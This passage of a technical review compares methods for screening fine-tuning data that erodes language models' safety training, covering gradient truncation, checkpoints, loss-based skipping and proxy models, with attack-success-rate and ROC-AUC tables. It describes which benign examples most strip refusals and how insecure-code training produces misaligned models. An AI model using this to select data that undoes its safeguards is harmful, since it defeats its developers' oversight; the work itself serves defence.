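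(p − y) · (p′ − y′) = p · p′ − p(w′) − p′(w) + [w = w′],

where the last term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. If the model expected neither token and made unrelated predictions at the two positions, the result is close to 1 for matching tokens and close to 0 otherwise. Similarity near the output thus depends heavily on shared wording, while the examples a safety screen looks for have little wording in common with harmful ones. The effect should weaken further down, and it may sometimes help. If a harmful reference and a harmless list both begin with "1.", the shared token could be part of what displaces a refusal.

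*DataShield* locates the clearest safety signal closer to the middle of the network, though it measures activations, not gradients. Using harmful requests that each have one complying and one refusing response, it finds the direction in activation space that separates the two kinds of response. For each layer, it then computes the share of the variance along that direction that lies between the two groups. This share peaks at layer 14 of 32 in Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, and at layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Top-block gradients can still reflect this signal, because each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. But they leave out how training would change the weights in the middle layers, where the distinction seems to form.

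Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found the opposite pattern in gradients. They defined a reversion direction by subtracting an aligned model's weights from those of the pretrained model it came from. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradients of 500 Dolly examples, using only the 1,000 weights in each part of the network that alignment had changed most. In the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, examples with larger gradients had higher similarity, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.39 for two of the attention matrices. In the middle layers the correlation was 0.06 and not statistically significant. Llama-3.1-8B also showed no effect in the middle layers, but its last layer was less clear, with correlations of 0.33 for one attention matrix, 0.18 for the feed-forward part and −0.05 for the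 layer as a whole.

This is weak support for scoring the top of the network. The similarities themselves hardly differed (0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones in Qwen's clearest case). Bach and colleagues also interpret a positive similarity as a push back toward the pretrained model, but by their definitions it is a push away from that model, because gradient descent steps against the gradient. Their result is better evidence of where large and moderate gradients differ than of which way they move the model.

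A developer who trusts the middle layers more can score them and still save compute, because passing the gradient down through a block takes about half the compute of its full backward pass. Scoring blocks 13 to 16 of 32 requires passing the gradient through 20 blocks but computing weight gradients for only four, which takes about 1.75 units in total. That is 40% more than scoring the top four blocks and 42% less than scoring all of them. Scoring the examples with both sets of layers, using the same references, and then fine-tuning on the examples where the two disagree would test which layers predict the damage better.

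### Scoring only the first tokens of a response

He and colleagues computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each response because the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing or answering. This also saves compute, since a language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, and a program can therefore discard everything after the tenth response token before the forward pass. With a 50-token prompt and a 200-token response, the model processes 60 tokens instead of 250, a saving of 76%. The saving is only 4% for a question about a 1,000-token document with a 50-token answer.

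Their ablation compared scoring on ten tokens with scoring on five. Fine-tuning on the 100 top-scored examples gave an ASR of 54.8% with ten tokens and 44.8% with five, while the bottom-scored examples gave 6.5% and 5.8%. The top examples selected with ten tokens were therefore more damaging, but they tried no longer cut-off, so the trend might continue past ten. The gap is also close to the noise. Their main experiment on Alpaca, with the same stated settings as the ten-token run, gave 66.5%. They do not name the ablation's dataset, but the low ASR for its bottom-scored examples matches Alpaca's. If it did use Alpaca, two runs of the same configuration differed by more than the five-token and ten-token runs did.

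Truncation can improve a score when the signal is at the start of the response. Suppose only the first ten tokens of a 200-token response carry a safety signal, while every token adds independent noise. Compared with averaging over those ten tokens, averaging over all 200 divides the signal by 20 but the noise only by √20, so the ten-token score has about 4.5 times the signal-to-noise ratio. This may be why He and colleagues found the early gradients more informative.

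It fails when the risk comes late. The example that Li and colleagues found in the fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B, a disclaimer followed by compliance, is a good test. Suppose such a response has 200 tokens. The first ten are words of caution, and each pushes the two-sided score toward refusal by 0.3. The next 40 are neutral, and the remaining 150 each push it toward compliance by 0.1. The average over the whole response is

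(−10 × 0.3 + 150 × 0.1) / 200 = +0.06,

while the ten-token average is −0.3. Normalising the gradients would change the size of both numbers but not their sign. Full-response scoring would rank this example as mildly risky, and the ten-token score would place it among the safest in the dataset, where a filter would keep it.

*DataShield* makes this objection to He and colleagues' method, arguing that the important signals often come later in the response. To test rival screens, it scored Alpaca and Dolly with each one, fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 highest-scored and the 1,000 lowest-scored examples, and measured ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests. The table compares the ten-token gradient score with *DataShield*'s own, which uses activations averaged over the whole response (ASR in %).

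| Model and dataset | Random 1,000 | Ten-token gradients, top | Ten-token gradients, bottom | *DataShield*, top | *DataShield*, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 36.8 | 51.3 | 30.0 | 63.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama3-8B, Dolly | 37.0 | 79.3 | 55.5 | 91.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Alpaca | 26.3 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 47.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 21.5 | 75.8 | 31.5 | 84.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 26.3 | 37.3 | 12.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
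| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 26.8 | 72.5 | 46.5 | 83.5 | 10.2 |

In all six settings, the examples that the ten-token score ranked highest did more damage than a random draw. The examples it ranked lowest were safer than a random draw on Alpaca but less safe on Dolly for every model, so a screen that kept the 1,000 lowest-scored Dolly examples would have made the models less safe than random selection. The whole-response score put safer examples at the bottom in every setting.

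*DataShield* also replaces gradients with activations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of truncation. Isolating it would require running the same gradient score with and without truncation. He and colleagues' own bottom list on Dolly was also worse than random, so the weakness does not come from the re-implementation.

Other evidence in *DataShield* is mixed. The Dolly responses it ranks as riskiest are much longer than those it ranks as safest, so a ten-token score ignores most of their text. But after fine-tuning on the risky examples, the models' predictions on harmful requests differed most from the original model's in the first few tokens of the answer. This shift doesn't necessarily come from the early part of the training examples, because the same weights produce every token, and training on the end of a long answer can change how the model begins its answers.

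Reddy and colleagues found truncation effective on the maths task but rejected it because they doubted that it would work on longer documents. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, scores the whole document. Because its backward pass covers only four blocks, a developer could compute both a truncated score and a full-response score with little extra compute. This would require one forward pass over the full response and two four-block backward passes, one from the loss on the first ten tokens and one from the loss on all tokens. Together they take at most 1.5 units, compared with 1.25 for the full-response score alone. The developer could then review examples that score high on either.

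### One checkpoint or several

The formula for a single training step covers only the weights at that step. TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues) adds up the inner products over a whole run, in practice by summing over saved checkpoints, each weighted by its learning rate. LESS (Xia and colleagues) does the same with cosine similarities. Each checkpoint requires another pass over all the candidates, so four checkpoints take four times the compute of one.

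Scoring only at the starting weights assumes that the gradients keep the same size and direction throughout training. Suppose that example A has raw inner products with a harmful reference of 0.08, 0.02, 0 and 0 at four checkpoints, because the model soon has nothing left to learn from it. Example B has 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The starting checkpoint ranks A first, but with equal learning rates B has the larger total, 0.17 against 0.10. Adding checkpoints only partly fixes this for a normalised score such as cosine similarity, which captures changes in the gradients' direction but not in their size. An example the model has already learned therefore counts as much as one it is still learning.

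Gradients computed at the start of training have less time to go out of date in a short run. He and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 steps (100 examples in batches of 20 for five epochs), while Reddy and colleagues trained on Tulu 3 for 2,297 steps. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only some of the effects of training and suggest adding checkpoints to find data that is harmful throughout the run and across training settings.

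The correlation formula for blocks also applies to checkpoints, with L = 4 and k = 1. If scores at any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the starting score has a correlation of 0.79 with the four-checkpoint sum, which is enough only for a coarse filter. If the correlation between checkpoints is 0.9, the starting score's correlation with the sum rises to 0.96, and the extra checkpoints are hardly worth the compute.

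Methods that use several checkpoints have done better in direct comparisons, but the number of checkpoints was not the only difference. In the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints, beat EK-FAC, which uses one, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Xia and colleagues' gain from a warm-up may also have causes other than the four checkpoints. For safety screening, the early drift that Wang and colleagues found makes the starting point a reasonable choice if only one checkpoint is used.

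Reddy and colleagues' control for the insecure-code test is the clearest evidence that scoring with the starting weights can miss a harmful link. They repeated the scoring using the versions of the models that had not yet been fine-tuned on insecure code. The table gives the ROC-AUC for distinguishing insecure code from closely matched secure code.

| Scoring model | Before insecure-code fine-tuning | After |
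|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

With Mistral's gradients from before fine-tuning, secure code wrongly scored higher than insecure code slightly more often than not. Qwen's result was near chance before fine-tuning and only a little better after. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and general malice appears in gradients only once the model has become misaligned. A developer who screened this dataset with the original Mistral model would have had no warning.

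The fine-tuned models had also trained on the 6,000 insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Text that a model has trained on tends to produce a different kind of gradient from new text. The references were the models' own malicious answers, to which the models also assign high probability. Some of the separation could therefore reflect familiarity instead of a shared harmful direction. Scoring insecure code that the models had not trained on would remove this ambiguity.

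Reddy and colleagues built SafeTulu with a scoring model that had not trained on the data, and it still worked. Their explanation is that the insecure-code link is unusually indirect, because a narrow programming habit has to connect to malice in unrelated conversations. This connection may depend on the state of the model far more than the general pull toward compliance that SafeTulu targets does. The explanation is plausible but untested, and it implies that screening at the starting weights works best on the kind of damage researchers already understand.

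A developer worried about the indirect kind could train a disposable copy of the model on the suspect data and use it for scoring. One epoch of training takes about three units per example, which raises the total with four-block scoring from 1.25 units to 4.25. The developer would also need harmful references that match the new behaviour. Reddy and colleagues got theirs by questioning the misaligned model. The approach is therefore better suited to tracing a problem after it appears than to screening new data.

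### Skipping examples by their loss

Computing an example's loss takes only a forward pass, so a method can use the losses to choose which examples need a gradient. Bach and colleagues do this for each batch during training. They keep the examples whose loss is within one standard deviation of the batch average. They drop those with very low loss because the model has probably memorised them already, and those with very high loss as outliers. They then compute gradients for the remaining examples and train on the ones whose gradient norms are closest to the median, by default up to a fifth of the batch. About 68% of examples pass the loss filter, as expected for a normal distribution, so the method computes about 32% fewer gradients. Because selection happens during training, it always uses the current weights, which avoids stale checkpoints.

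This method selects examples by gradient size and uses no harmful or safe references. Bach and colleagues support it with fine-tuning runs on 3,000 Dolly examples each. For Qwen2.5-7B, the examples with the largest gradients gave an ASR of 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for random examples and 5.8% for those with moderate gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%. In a separate comparison, examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with moderate-gradient ones.

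Gradient size on Dolly is mostly related to response length, with shorter responses having larger gradients, as it was when raw inner products favoured short answers. Bach and colleagues found that responses averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group, 54.6 in the moderate group and 201.7 in the small group. More than 40% of the large-gradient group were classification and closed question-answering tasks, whose answers are labels or phrases from a given text.

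*DataShield* puts the same two categories among the safest in Dolly and the long, open-ended answers among the riskiest. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B, so they disagree about the same data and nearly the same model. *DataShield*'s ranking produced a much larger difference in ASR. On DirectHarm4, ASR was 83.5% for its top list and 10.2% for its bottom list, compared with 18.4% for large gradients and 5.8% for moderate ones on a different set of requests. The training settings and list sizes also differed, so the comparison only suggests that direction is a better screening signal than gradient size.

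Loss-based skipping works poorly for a reference-based screen, which must either keep or discard the 32% of examples it never scores. If it keeps them, any harmful ones enter the training data. Long responses tend to have low loss, so the skipped group may well include many of the open-ended answers that *DataShield* finds riskiest. If the screen discards them, it removes more than the usual fifth of the data before comparing any example with a harmful reference. The cut also depends on the batch, so the same example can be scored in one batch and skipped in another.

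Skipping also saves less than 32% of the compute, because the forward pass still runs for every example. With all the layers scored, the total falls from 3 units to 1 + 0.68 × 2 = 2.36, a saving of 21%. To achieve this, the program must hold the whole batch's activations in memory until it knows which examples survive. If it runs a separate forward pass to get the losses and then starts again for the survivors, the total is 1 + 0.68 × 3 = 3.04 units, slightly more than scoring everything. With only the top four blocks scored, skipping reduces the total from 1.25 units to 1.17 at best, a 6% saving, and leaves about a third of the data unscored.

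## Scoring on a smaller proxy model

Screening that skips layers, tokens or checkpoints still needs at least one forward pass through the target model for every example. Scoring with a smaller proxy model avoids this. The compute for a pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a one-billion-weight model needs about an eighth of the compute that an eight-billion-weight model needs to score an example. One set of scores can also be used for several target models. The drawback is that the scores are computed on a different network from the one being fine-tuned.

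Two models' gradients can be compared through inner products, since each model produces one number for each pair of candidate and reference examples. They cannot be compared entry by entry because the models have different weights. Xia and colleagues state that data selected with one model should suit another if the inner products between examples' gradients are roughly equal in both. Ranking requires less, because the order would be the same even if every similarity in the proxy were half its value in the target.

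The two-sided score is harder for a proxy to reproduce than a one-sided score. Suppose that in the target model, candidate A has a similarity of 0.10 to the harmful references and 0.06 to the safe ones, while candidate B has 0.05 and 0. Subtracting the safe similarity from the harmful one gives scores of 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, so B is riskier. A proxy that doubles the harmful similarities but not the safe ones gives 0.14 and 0.10, and so ranks A as riskier. It gets the combined order wrong even though it orders the candidates correctly on each similarity separately.

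### Same ranking, same effect or equal results

Research on proxies supports three claims that are easy to confuse. Rank agreement means the proxy and the target rank the same examples in nearly the same order. Transfer means the examples a proxy picks have the predicted effect on the target model, compared with random examples. Parity means selecting with the proxy works as well as selecting with the target's own gradients.

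Perfect rank agreement would guarantee parity, because both models would select the same examples. Neither transfer nor parity implies rank agreement. For example, two models could select entirely different sets of 100 list-style answers from Alpaca that do the same damage. Parity also means little without transfer, because a proxy easily matches a target whose own selection is no better than random.

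A safety filter needs transfer, but rank agreement would still be useful to know because it can be measured without fine-tuning and applies to any cut-off. A transfer result applies only to the cut-off and training settings of one experiment. The table shows which claim each test is relevant to.

| Test | Scoring model | Target model | Measurement | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Three other chat models | ASR after fine-tuning | Transfer |
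| Xia and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B | Task accuracy | Transfer and parity |
| Chen and colleagues, toy network | Compressed copy | Four-layer network | Spearman correlation | Rank agreement |
| Chen and colleagues, language models | Compressed copy or smaller relative | Models of 3B to 7B weights | Task accuracy | Parity |
| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | Models of 0.5B to 32B weights | None | ROC-AUC on labelled code | None directly |

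### Off-the-shelf proxies

The simplest proxy is an existing smaller model. The most direct safety evidence for using one comes from He and colleagues, who picked 100 Alpaca examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat and then fine-tuned three other chat models on them. The table gives the average ASR (%) over five runs.

| Fine-tuned model | Random 100 | Top 100 by gradients | Top 100 by hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
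| Llama-2-7B-Chat (the scoring model) | 13.0 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8 | 61.8 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

On Llama-2-13B, the gradient-selected examples did nearly as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave an ASR of 65.2%. The result also held for Dolly, where ASR on the 13B model was 64.3% for the selected examples and 19.7% for random ones. The effect was smaller outside the Llama-2 family. The rise over random examples was 33 points on Llama-2-13B, 17 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Gemma-7B. The two smaller rises are each about three times their standard error, so they are probably real. Part of the drop on Gemma may come from the lower learning rate He and colleagues used for it (2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵).

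These results show transfer but don't settle the other claims. He and colleagues did not rank Alpaca with the other three models, so we don't know whether ranking with those models would have selected the same examples, or worse ones. Only Llama-2-13B is much larger than the scoring model. The other two are about the same size, so they test a change of model family rather than a saving in compute. The selection was also only the top 0.2% of the dataset, while a filter that removes a fifth of the data also depends on how the next 10,000 examples are ranked.

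Hidden states transferred at least as well as gradients, which suggests that much of the shared signal is coarse. Of the top 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradients, 45 were requests for a list. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 list examples, found by keyword and drawn at random, ASR was 39.4%. With 100 maths examples, it was 56.3%. Format and subject alone therefore produced between half and four fifths of the rise that gradient selection achieved. If fine-tuning on lists and maths makes many chat models less safe, almost any proxy would find harmful examples for them, even if its fine-grained ranking differed from theirs.

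The safety work lacks a test of whether a proxy model selects data as well as the target model does, but Xia and colleagues ran one for task accuracy. They used LESS to select 5% of their data, once with Llama-2-7B and once with the target model itself.

| Target model | Benchmark | Random | Selected by Llama-2-7B | Selected by the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
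| | TyDiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| | BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| | TyDiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Llama-2-7B's selection beat random data in all six rows, and it beat the target's own selection in three, lost in two and tied in one. Averaged over the benchmarks, it scored about a point higher than the target's own selection on Llama-2-13B and level with it on Mistral. Xia and colleagues take this as support for their condition that the inner products are roughly equal in the two models. This support is weak because they compared accuracy, not inner products, and different selections can give similar accuracy.

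A further experiment shows how small a proxy can be and still help. Xia and colleagues selected data for TyDiQA using proxies with 14 million, 410 million and one billion weights from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. They used one training seed for each proxy. The table gives the scores (%).

| Target model | Random | 14M proxy | 410M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
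| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that even the 14M model selects data effectively for larger models, although it cannot do the task itself. These figures give that conclusion little support. The 14M model's gain over random data was 0.9 points on the 410M target, 0.6 on the 1B target and zero on the 6.9B target, which is about 500 times its size. With 1,713 test questions, sampling error alone is about a point. Only the 1B proxy, a seventh of the target's size, noticeably helped the 6.9B model.

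### Proxies that use loss instead of gradients

A small model can guide data selection without computing per-example gradients. SmallToLarge, which Yu Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses fine-tuning data for a large model by summarising loss trajectories from a small one, which record each example's loss at successive points in training. Chen and colleagues place it among the proxy methods that rely mainly on loss.

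A loss trajectory gives little information about safety. When a model takes a training step on a batch with average gradient ḡ, the loss on example z falls by about η g(z) · ḡ, so the trajectory tracks how well z aligns with the rest of the training data. It includes no comparison with known harmful examples, which a safety screen needs, and two examples with the same loss curve can have opposite safety scores. Trajectories may still help a developer select examples from different kinds of data.

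Loss can provide that comparison if the references move the weights instead. Shift the proxy's weights by a small step −η(H − S). The loss on a candidate then falls by about

η g(z) · (H − S),

so the difference between its loss before and after the shift, divided by η, approximates the two-sided score. Each candidate needs two forward passes and no backward pass. The method has two weaknesses. It does not yield the length of g(z), so short responses with large gradients would again crowd the top of the ranking. It also subtracts two nearly equal losses, which makes it sensitive to rounding at low numerical precision.

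### Building a proxy from the target model

Off-the-shelf models come in a few fixed sizes, and a developer cannot bring one closer to the target model. IProX, by Chen and colleagues, compresses the target model and trains the compressed copy to produce gradients similar to the target's.

Compression starts with one weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, and replaces it with a product of two thinner matrices:

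W ≈ U V,

where U is m × r and V is r × n. This reduces mn weights to r(m + n). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank r of 1,024 halves the count. The standard way to find U and V is singular value decomposition (SVD), which minimises the total squared difference between the entries of W and U V.

In the test described earlier, Chen and colleagues used SVD to compress a four-layer network they had trained on a synthetic classification task. Light compression left the loss fairly stable but sharply lowered the Spearman correlation between the compressed network's influence scores and the original's. One likely reason is that the loss is an average, so errors on different examples can cancel, while a ranking depends on the accuracy of each example's score. Compression can also introduce errors into both gradients in an inner product, since each is backpropagated through every compressed layer.

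To protect the ranking, IProX changes what the compression minimises. Write a for a layer's input activation and b for its output gradient, as before. For single-token examples, the layer's contribution to the influence of z on h is

(b(z) · b(h)) (a(z) · a(h)).

Replacing W with W + E, where E is the compression error, leaves the layer's own input unchanged, so the error reaches this contribution through b. To first order, the error changes the loss on z by

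e(z) = b(z) · E a(z).

Chen and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the average change in the layer's influence scores is at most a constant times the square root of the average of e(z)². They therefore choose the compressed matrix that makes this average smallest. If a and b vary independently, the quantity to minimise is

‖ C_b^(1/2) E C_a^(1/2) ‖²,

where C_a is the average of a aᵀ over a sample of data and C_b is the average of b bᵀ. These second-moment matrices record the directions in which activations are usually large and those in which the loss is most sensitive to the layer's output. Errors in those directions now count for more. The solution is to apply ordinary SVD to C_b^(1/2) W C_a^(1/2), keep the r largest components and undo the weighting.

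Suppose W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and a developer may keep only one component. Ordinary SVD keeps the 3. If the first input direction has a mean square of 0.01 in real data and the second has 1, with equal output gradients, the reweighted entries are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 1 × 1 = 1. IProX therefore keeps the smaller weight, because real inputs are much larger in its direction.

On the synthetic task, this reweighting preserved the rank correlation much better than ordinary SVD, with a similar loss. The theory is less secure. The quantity e(z) is the first-order change in an example's own loss, and linking it to influence requires assuming that b(z) and E a(z) are never close to perpendicular. A compression can make e(z) small by violating this assumption, pushing its errors into directions perpendicular to b(z), and the gradient could still change a lot. So the case for IProX rests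 mostly on experiments, and the only one that measures rank agreement uses the toy network.

The second stage corrects errors that build up across layers. Let G be the target model's gradient for W on a batch of examples. If the proxy matched the target perfectly, its gradient for U would be G Vᵀ and its gradient for V would be Uᵀ G. IProX trains the proxy to reduce the angle between its actual gradients and these two products, averaged over layers. Because the comparison takes place in the smaller space of U and V, full-size gradients never have to be rebuilt from the proxy's. A second term in the training objective, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises the proxy when its next-token probabilities move away from the target's. Without this term, the proxy could match gradient directions while its outputs drifted.

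G Vᵀ and Uᵀ G have the same form as the gradients of a LoRA adapter, so even a perfectly aligned proxy would compare only the parts of the full gradients that U and V preserve. Unlike a new adapter's matrices, U and V come from the target's weights and data.

### What built proxies achieved

Chen and colleagues tested IProX on four target models. They scored each Dolly example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of a few reference examples. They then fully fine-tuned the target on the top 5% (about 750 examples) and measured accuracy on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA. The table gives the average accuracy over the three benchmarks, with the size of each proxy in brackets.

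| Target model | Selected by the target | Off-the-shelf proxy | Largest IProX proxy | Smallest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 48.97 (2.5B) | 47.54 (1.3B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 47.06 (3B) | 45.65 (1.6B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 65.32 (3.1B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 61.62 (5.8B) | 60.43 (3.3B) |

Every IProX proxy in the table beat the off-the-shelf one, but in most cases it was also bigger. Only the Qwen3-4B comparison is fair on size, with a 1.5B IProX proxy beating a 1.7B off-the-shelf model by 0.37 points. The results have no error bars, and a gap that small could easily be noise. Most of the larger differences come from TyDiQA, which has only nine reference examples. On MMLU, the choice of proxy changed accuracy by less than a point. The comparison also has no random-selection baseline, so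 it does not show how much any of the proxies helped.

The ablations are stronger evidence for the reweighting step. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with ordinary SVD and kept everything else, the average on Llama3.2-3B fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points. The 2.5B proxy made with ordinary SVD scored 46.63, below the off-the-shelf 1B model. Evidently, a compressed copy of the target is no better than a much smaller model from the same family unless the compression preserves the gradients. Removing the alignment stage lowered the TyDiQA score by 1.7 points at the lightest compression and about 4 at the heaviest.

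Two ways to build a proxy with less computation did worse. One keeps only the 70% of the target's blocks that change the hidden state most. The other uses the target to score 1% of the data, then trains a small model to predict the target's influence scores. On Llama3.2-3B these averaged 46.16 and 45.70, again below the off-the-shelf 1B model. On Gemma3-4B they were slightly above it, at 45.00 and 44.76.

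For three of the four targets, the largest IProX proxy selected better data than the target model did, and for Gemma3-4B all three proxy sizes did. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes identify more generalisable data, and they find that the selected sets are both closer to the target task and more varied than an off-the-shelf proxy's. Beating the target is not evidence that a proxy ranks examples as the target does. A proxy with exactly the same ranking would have selected the same 750 examples and, apart from variation between training runs, scored the same. If the 1.9-point gain on Gemma is real, the proxy's ranking must differ from the target's in ways that affect the score. The target's ranking is itself an estimate from one checkpoint, so a different estimate can beat it.

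The advantage depended on how much data the developer kept. When Chen and colleagues selected 1% of Dolly, the largest IProX proxy scored 47.21 on Llama3.2-3B, compared with 45.88 for the target's own selection. At 20%, the target's selection scored 47.88 and the best proxy scored 47.34. A safety filter that removes a fifth of the data has a cut-off of about 20% too.

None of these experiments measures safety, and two features of IProX could hurt a safety screen. First, it estimates the second moments from a tenth of a 1% sample of the candidate data, which for Dolly is about 15 examples. Ordinary instructions seldom trigger refusals, so the compression may discard directions that matter mainly for refusing. Second, the alignment data comes from the same 1% sample, so the KL anchor keeps the proxy's outputs close to the target's on ordinary requests but does little to preserve the target's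 response to harmful ones. A developer could add harmful requests to the sample, with both complying and refusing responses. Chen and colleagues show that the sample's composition matters, since replacing 30% of it with near-duplicates lowered the average on Llama3.2-3B from 47.54 to 46.48.

### When the signal does not carry over

The insecure-code tests were less encouraging. In the original version, each misaligned model scored the code against its own malicious answers. When Reddy and colleagues had each model use the other's answers instead, ROC-AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.832 for Mistral and from 0.604 to 0.247 for Qwen.

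A value of 0.247 is much worse than chance. It means secure code outscored insecure code about three times in four, so a filter based on those scores would have removed mostly the wrong examples. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model's gradients do not necessarily transfer to a different model's responses.

The swap tests whether references can move between models, whereas a proxy test would keep the references fixed and change the scoring model. Grouping the same numbers by reference set allows that comparison. The table includes both models as they were before insecure-code training.

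| Scoring model | References: Mistral's answers | References: Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, misaligned | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, misaligned | 0.247 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, original | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, original | 0.535 | 0.552 |

Within each column, the scoring model matters a great deal. Against Mistral's answers, the misaligned Mistral ranks insecure code above secure code in 86.5% of pairs, while the misaligned Qwen does so in only 24.7%. Ignoring ties, the two models must order at least 62% of those pairs in opposite ways. Against Qwen's answers, the minimum is 23%. This is a direct but partial measure of rank agreement on safety-relevant data, and the agreement is poor. Both scoring models are large, come from different families, and were misaligned by separate fine-tuning runs, so the result is weaker evidence about a small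 proxy from the target's own family.

Reddy and colleagues also varied size within one family, using Qwen2.5-Coder models that had not trained on the insecure code.

| Model size | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.507 | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.590 | 0.552 |

With 6,000 examples of each kind, sampling error near chance is about 0.005. The 0.5B model's result is indistinguishable from guessing, but the rise up to 14B is larger than sampling error can explain. Reddy and colleagues suggest in one place that smaller models may have a sharper signal than larger ones. The results support that only for the 7B and 14B models, which both beat the 32B one. From 0.5B to 14B, a smaller model always did worse. Elsewhere, Reddy and colleagues treat the size of the scoring model as something to test, which is the safer reading. All five values are too low for any of these models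 to be a useful screen for insecure code.

### Why general safety screening might transfer better

These failures seem at odds with SafeTulu, which Reddy and colleagues built with scores from a 0.6B model and which made several larger models safer. As with the failure at the starting weights, they argue that the link between insecure code and general malice is indirect and probably specific to one model in one state, while the tendency to comply should be more widely shared.

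Some of the evidence fits. If the pull toward compliance is shared, examples selected using one chat model should damage others without any special preparation, and those selected using Llama-2-7B did damage three other models. The damage was greatest within the same family, so the signal is not fully general, but it also occurred outside that family. The insecure-code signal was close to chance in every model that had not trained on such code, as expected if the link is state-specific.

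Another possible explanation is that general screening transfers because the contrast is easy. Reddy and colleagues tested insecure code against secure code with the same format, subject and typical length, so only the security flaws could separate the two groups. Alpaca and Tulu 3 contain lists, sums, essays, translations and chat, and a proxy can do well on such a mixture by picking up coarse traits that affect most models' gradients. The results for random lists and maths problems show how much coarse traits can influence the scores. If this explanation is right, a proxy might still fail to tell a damaging list from a harmless one.

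The references differ as well. The insecure-code tests used a small set of answers from the misaligned models, whereas the SafeTulu scores used 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers. A large, varied set that comes from neither model may be less sensitive to which model reads it. (The swapped references barely mattered to Mistral, so sensitivity to references varies by model too.)

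An experiment could separate the two explanations by using candidates that all share one format, such as list-style answers to similar requests. A small proxy would score them, and a larger model from another family would be fine-tuned on the top and bottom of the ranking. If the top still did clearly more damage, the proxy would be picking up something finer than format. He et al. partly answer this for a model that scores its own data. On GSM8K, where every example is a maths problem, Llama-2-7B's top selection did far more damage than its bottom selection. They did not report whether that ranking carries over to other models.

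Until someone runs such a test, developers can check a proxy on their own data. Scoring a random 5,000 examples with both the proxy and the target, against the same references, would take about half a percent of the compute needed to score all of Tulu 3 on the target. This would give the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores and estimate the overlap between their top fifths to within about three percentage points. The sample would be too small to check the proxy for finding the worst 0.2%, because it would contain only ten such examples.

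A proxy that agrees moderately well with the target model can still serve as a first pass. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 and both are normally distributed, removing the proxy's top fifth catches 65% of the target's top fifth. Rescoring the proxy's top two fifths with the target model and removing the higher-scoring half catches about 89%, and the target model scores only 40% of the data. Rescoring cannot recover examples that the proxy ranked low, so the method is a poor choice for harms like insecure code, where the proxy's ranking may be close to random or reversed.

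## The compute that remains after the shortcuts

A developer can combine these shortcuts, and a short formula shows what is left to compute. For N candidate examples and C checkpoints, the total is

N × C × (F + B) + projection + comparison + one-off costs.

F is the compute for one example's forward pass, and it grows with the number of weights in the scoring model and the number of tokens in the example. B is the compute for the part of the backward pass that the program still runs, which is 2F × k/L when it scores the top k of L blocks. The one-off compute includes running a warm-up, building a proxy and computing the references' gradients.

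### Which term dominates

Without any shortcuts, dense projection takes about five times as much arithmetic as the forward and backward passes for a 500-token example. With adapter gradients, as in LESS, it takes about a tenth as much as the passes. A dense projection takes the same time whatever the example's length, so its share rises for shorter texts, and at 50 tokens it takes about as much arithmetic as the passes.

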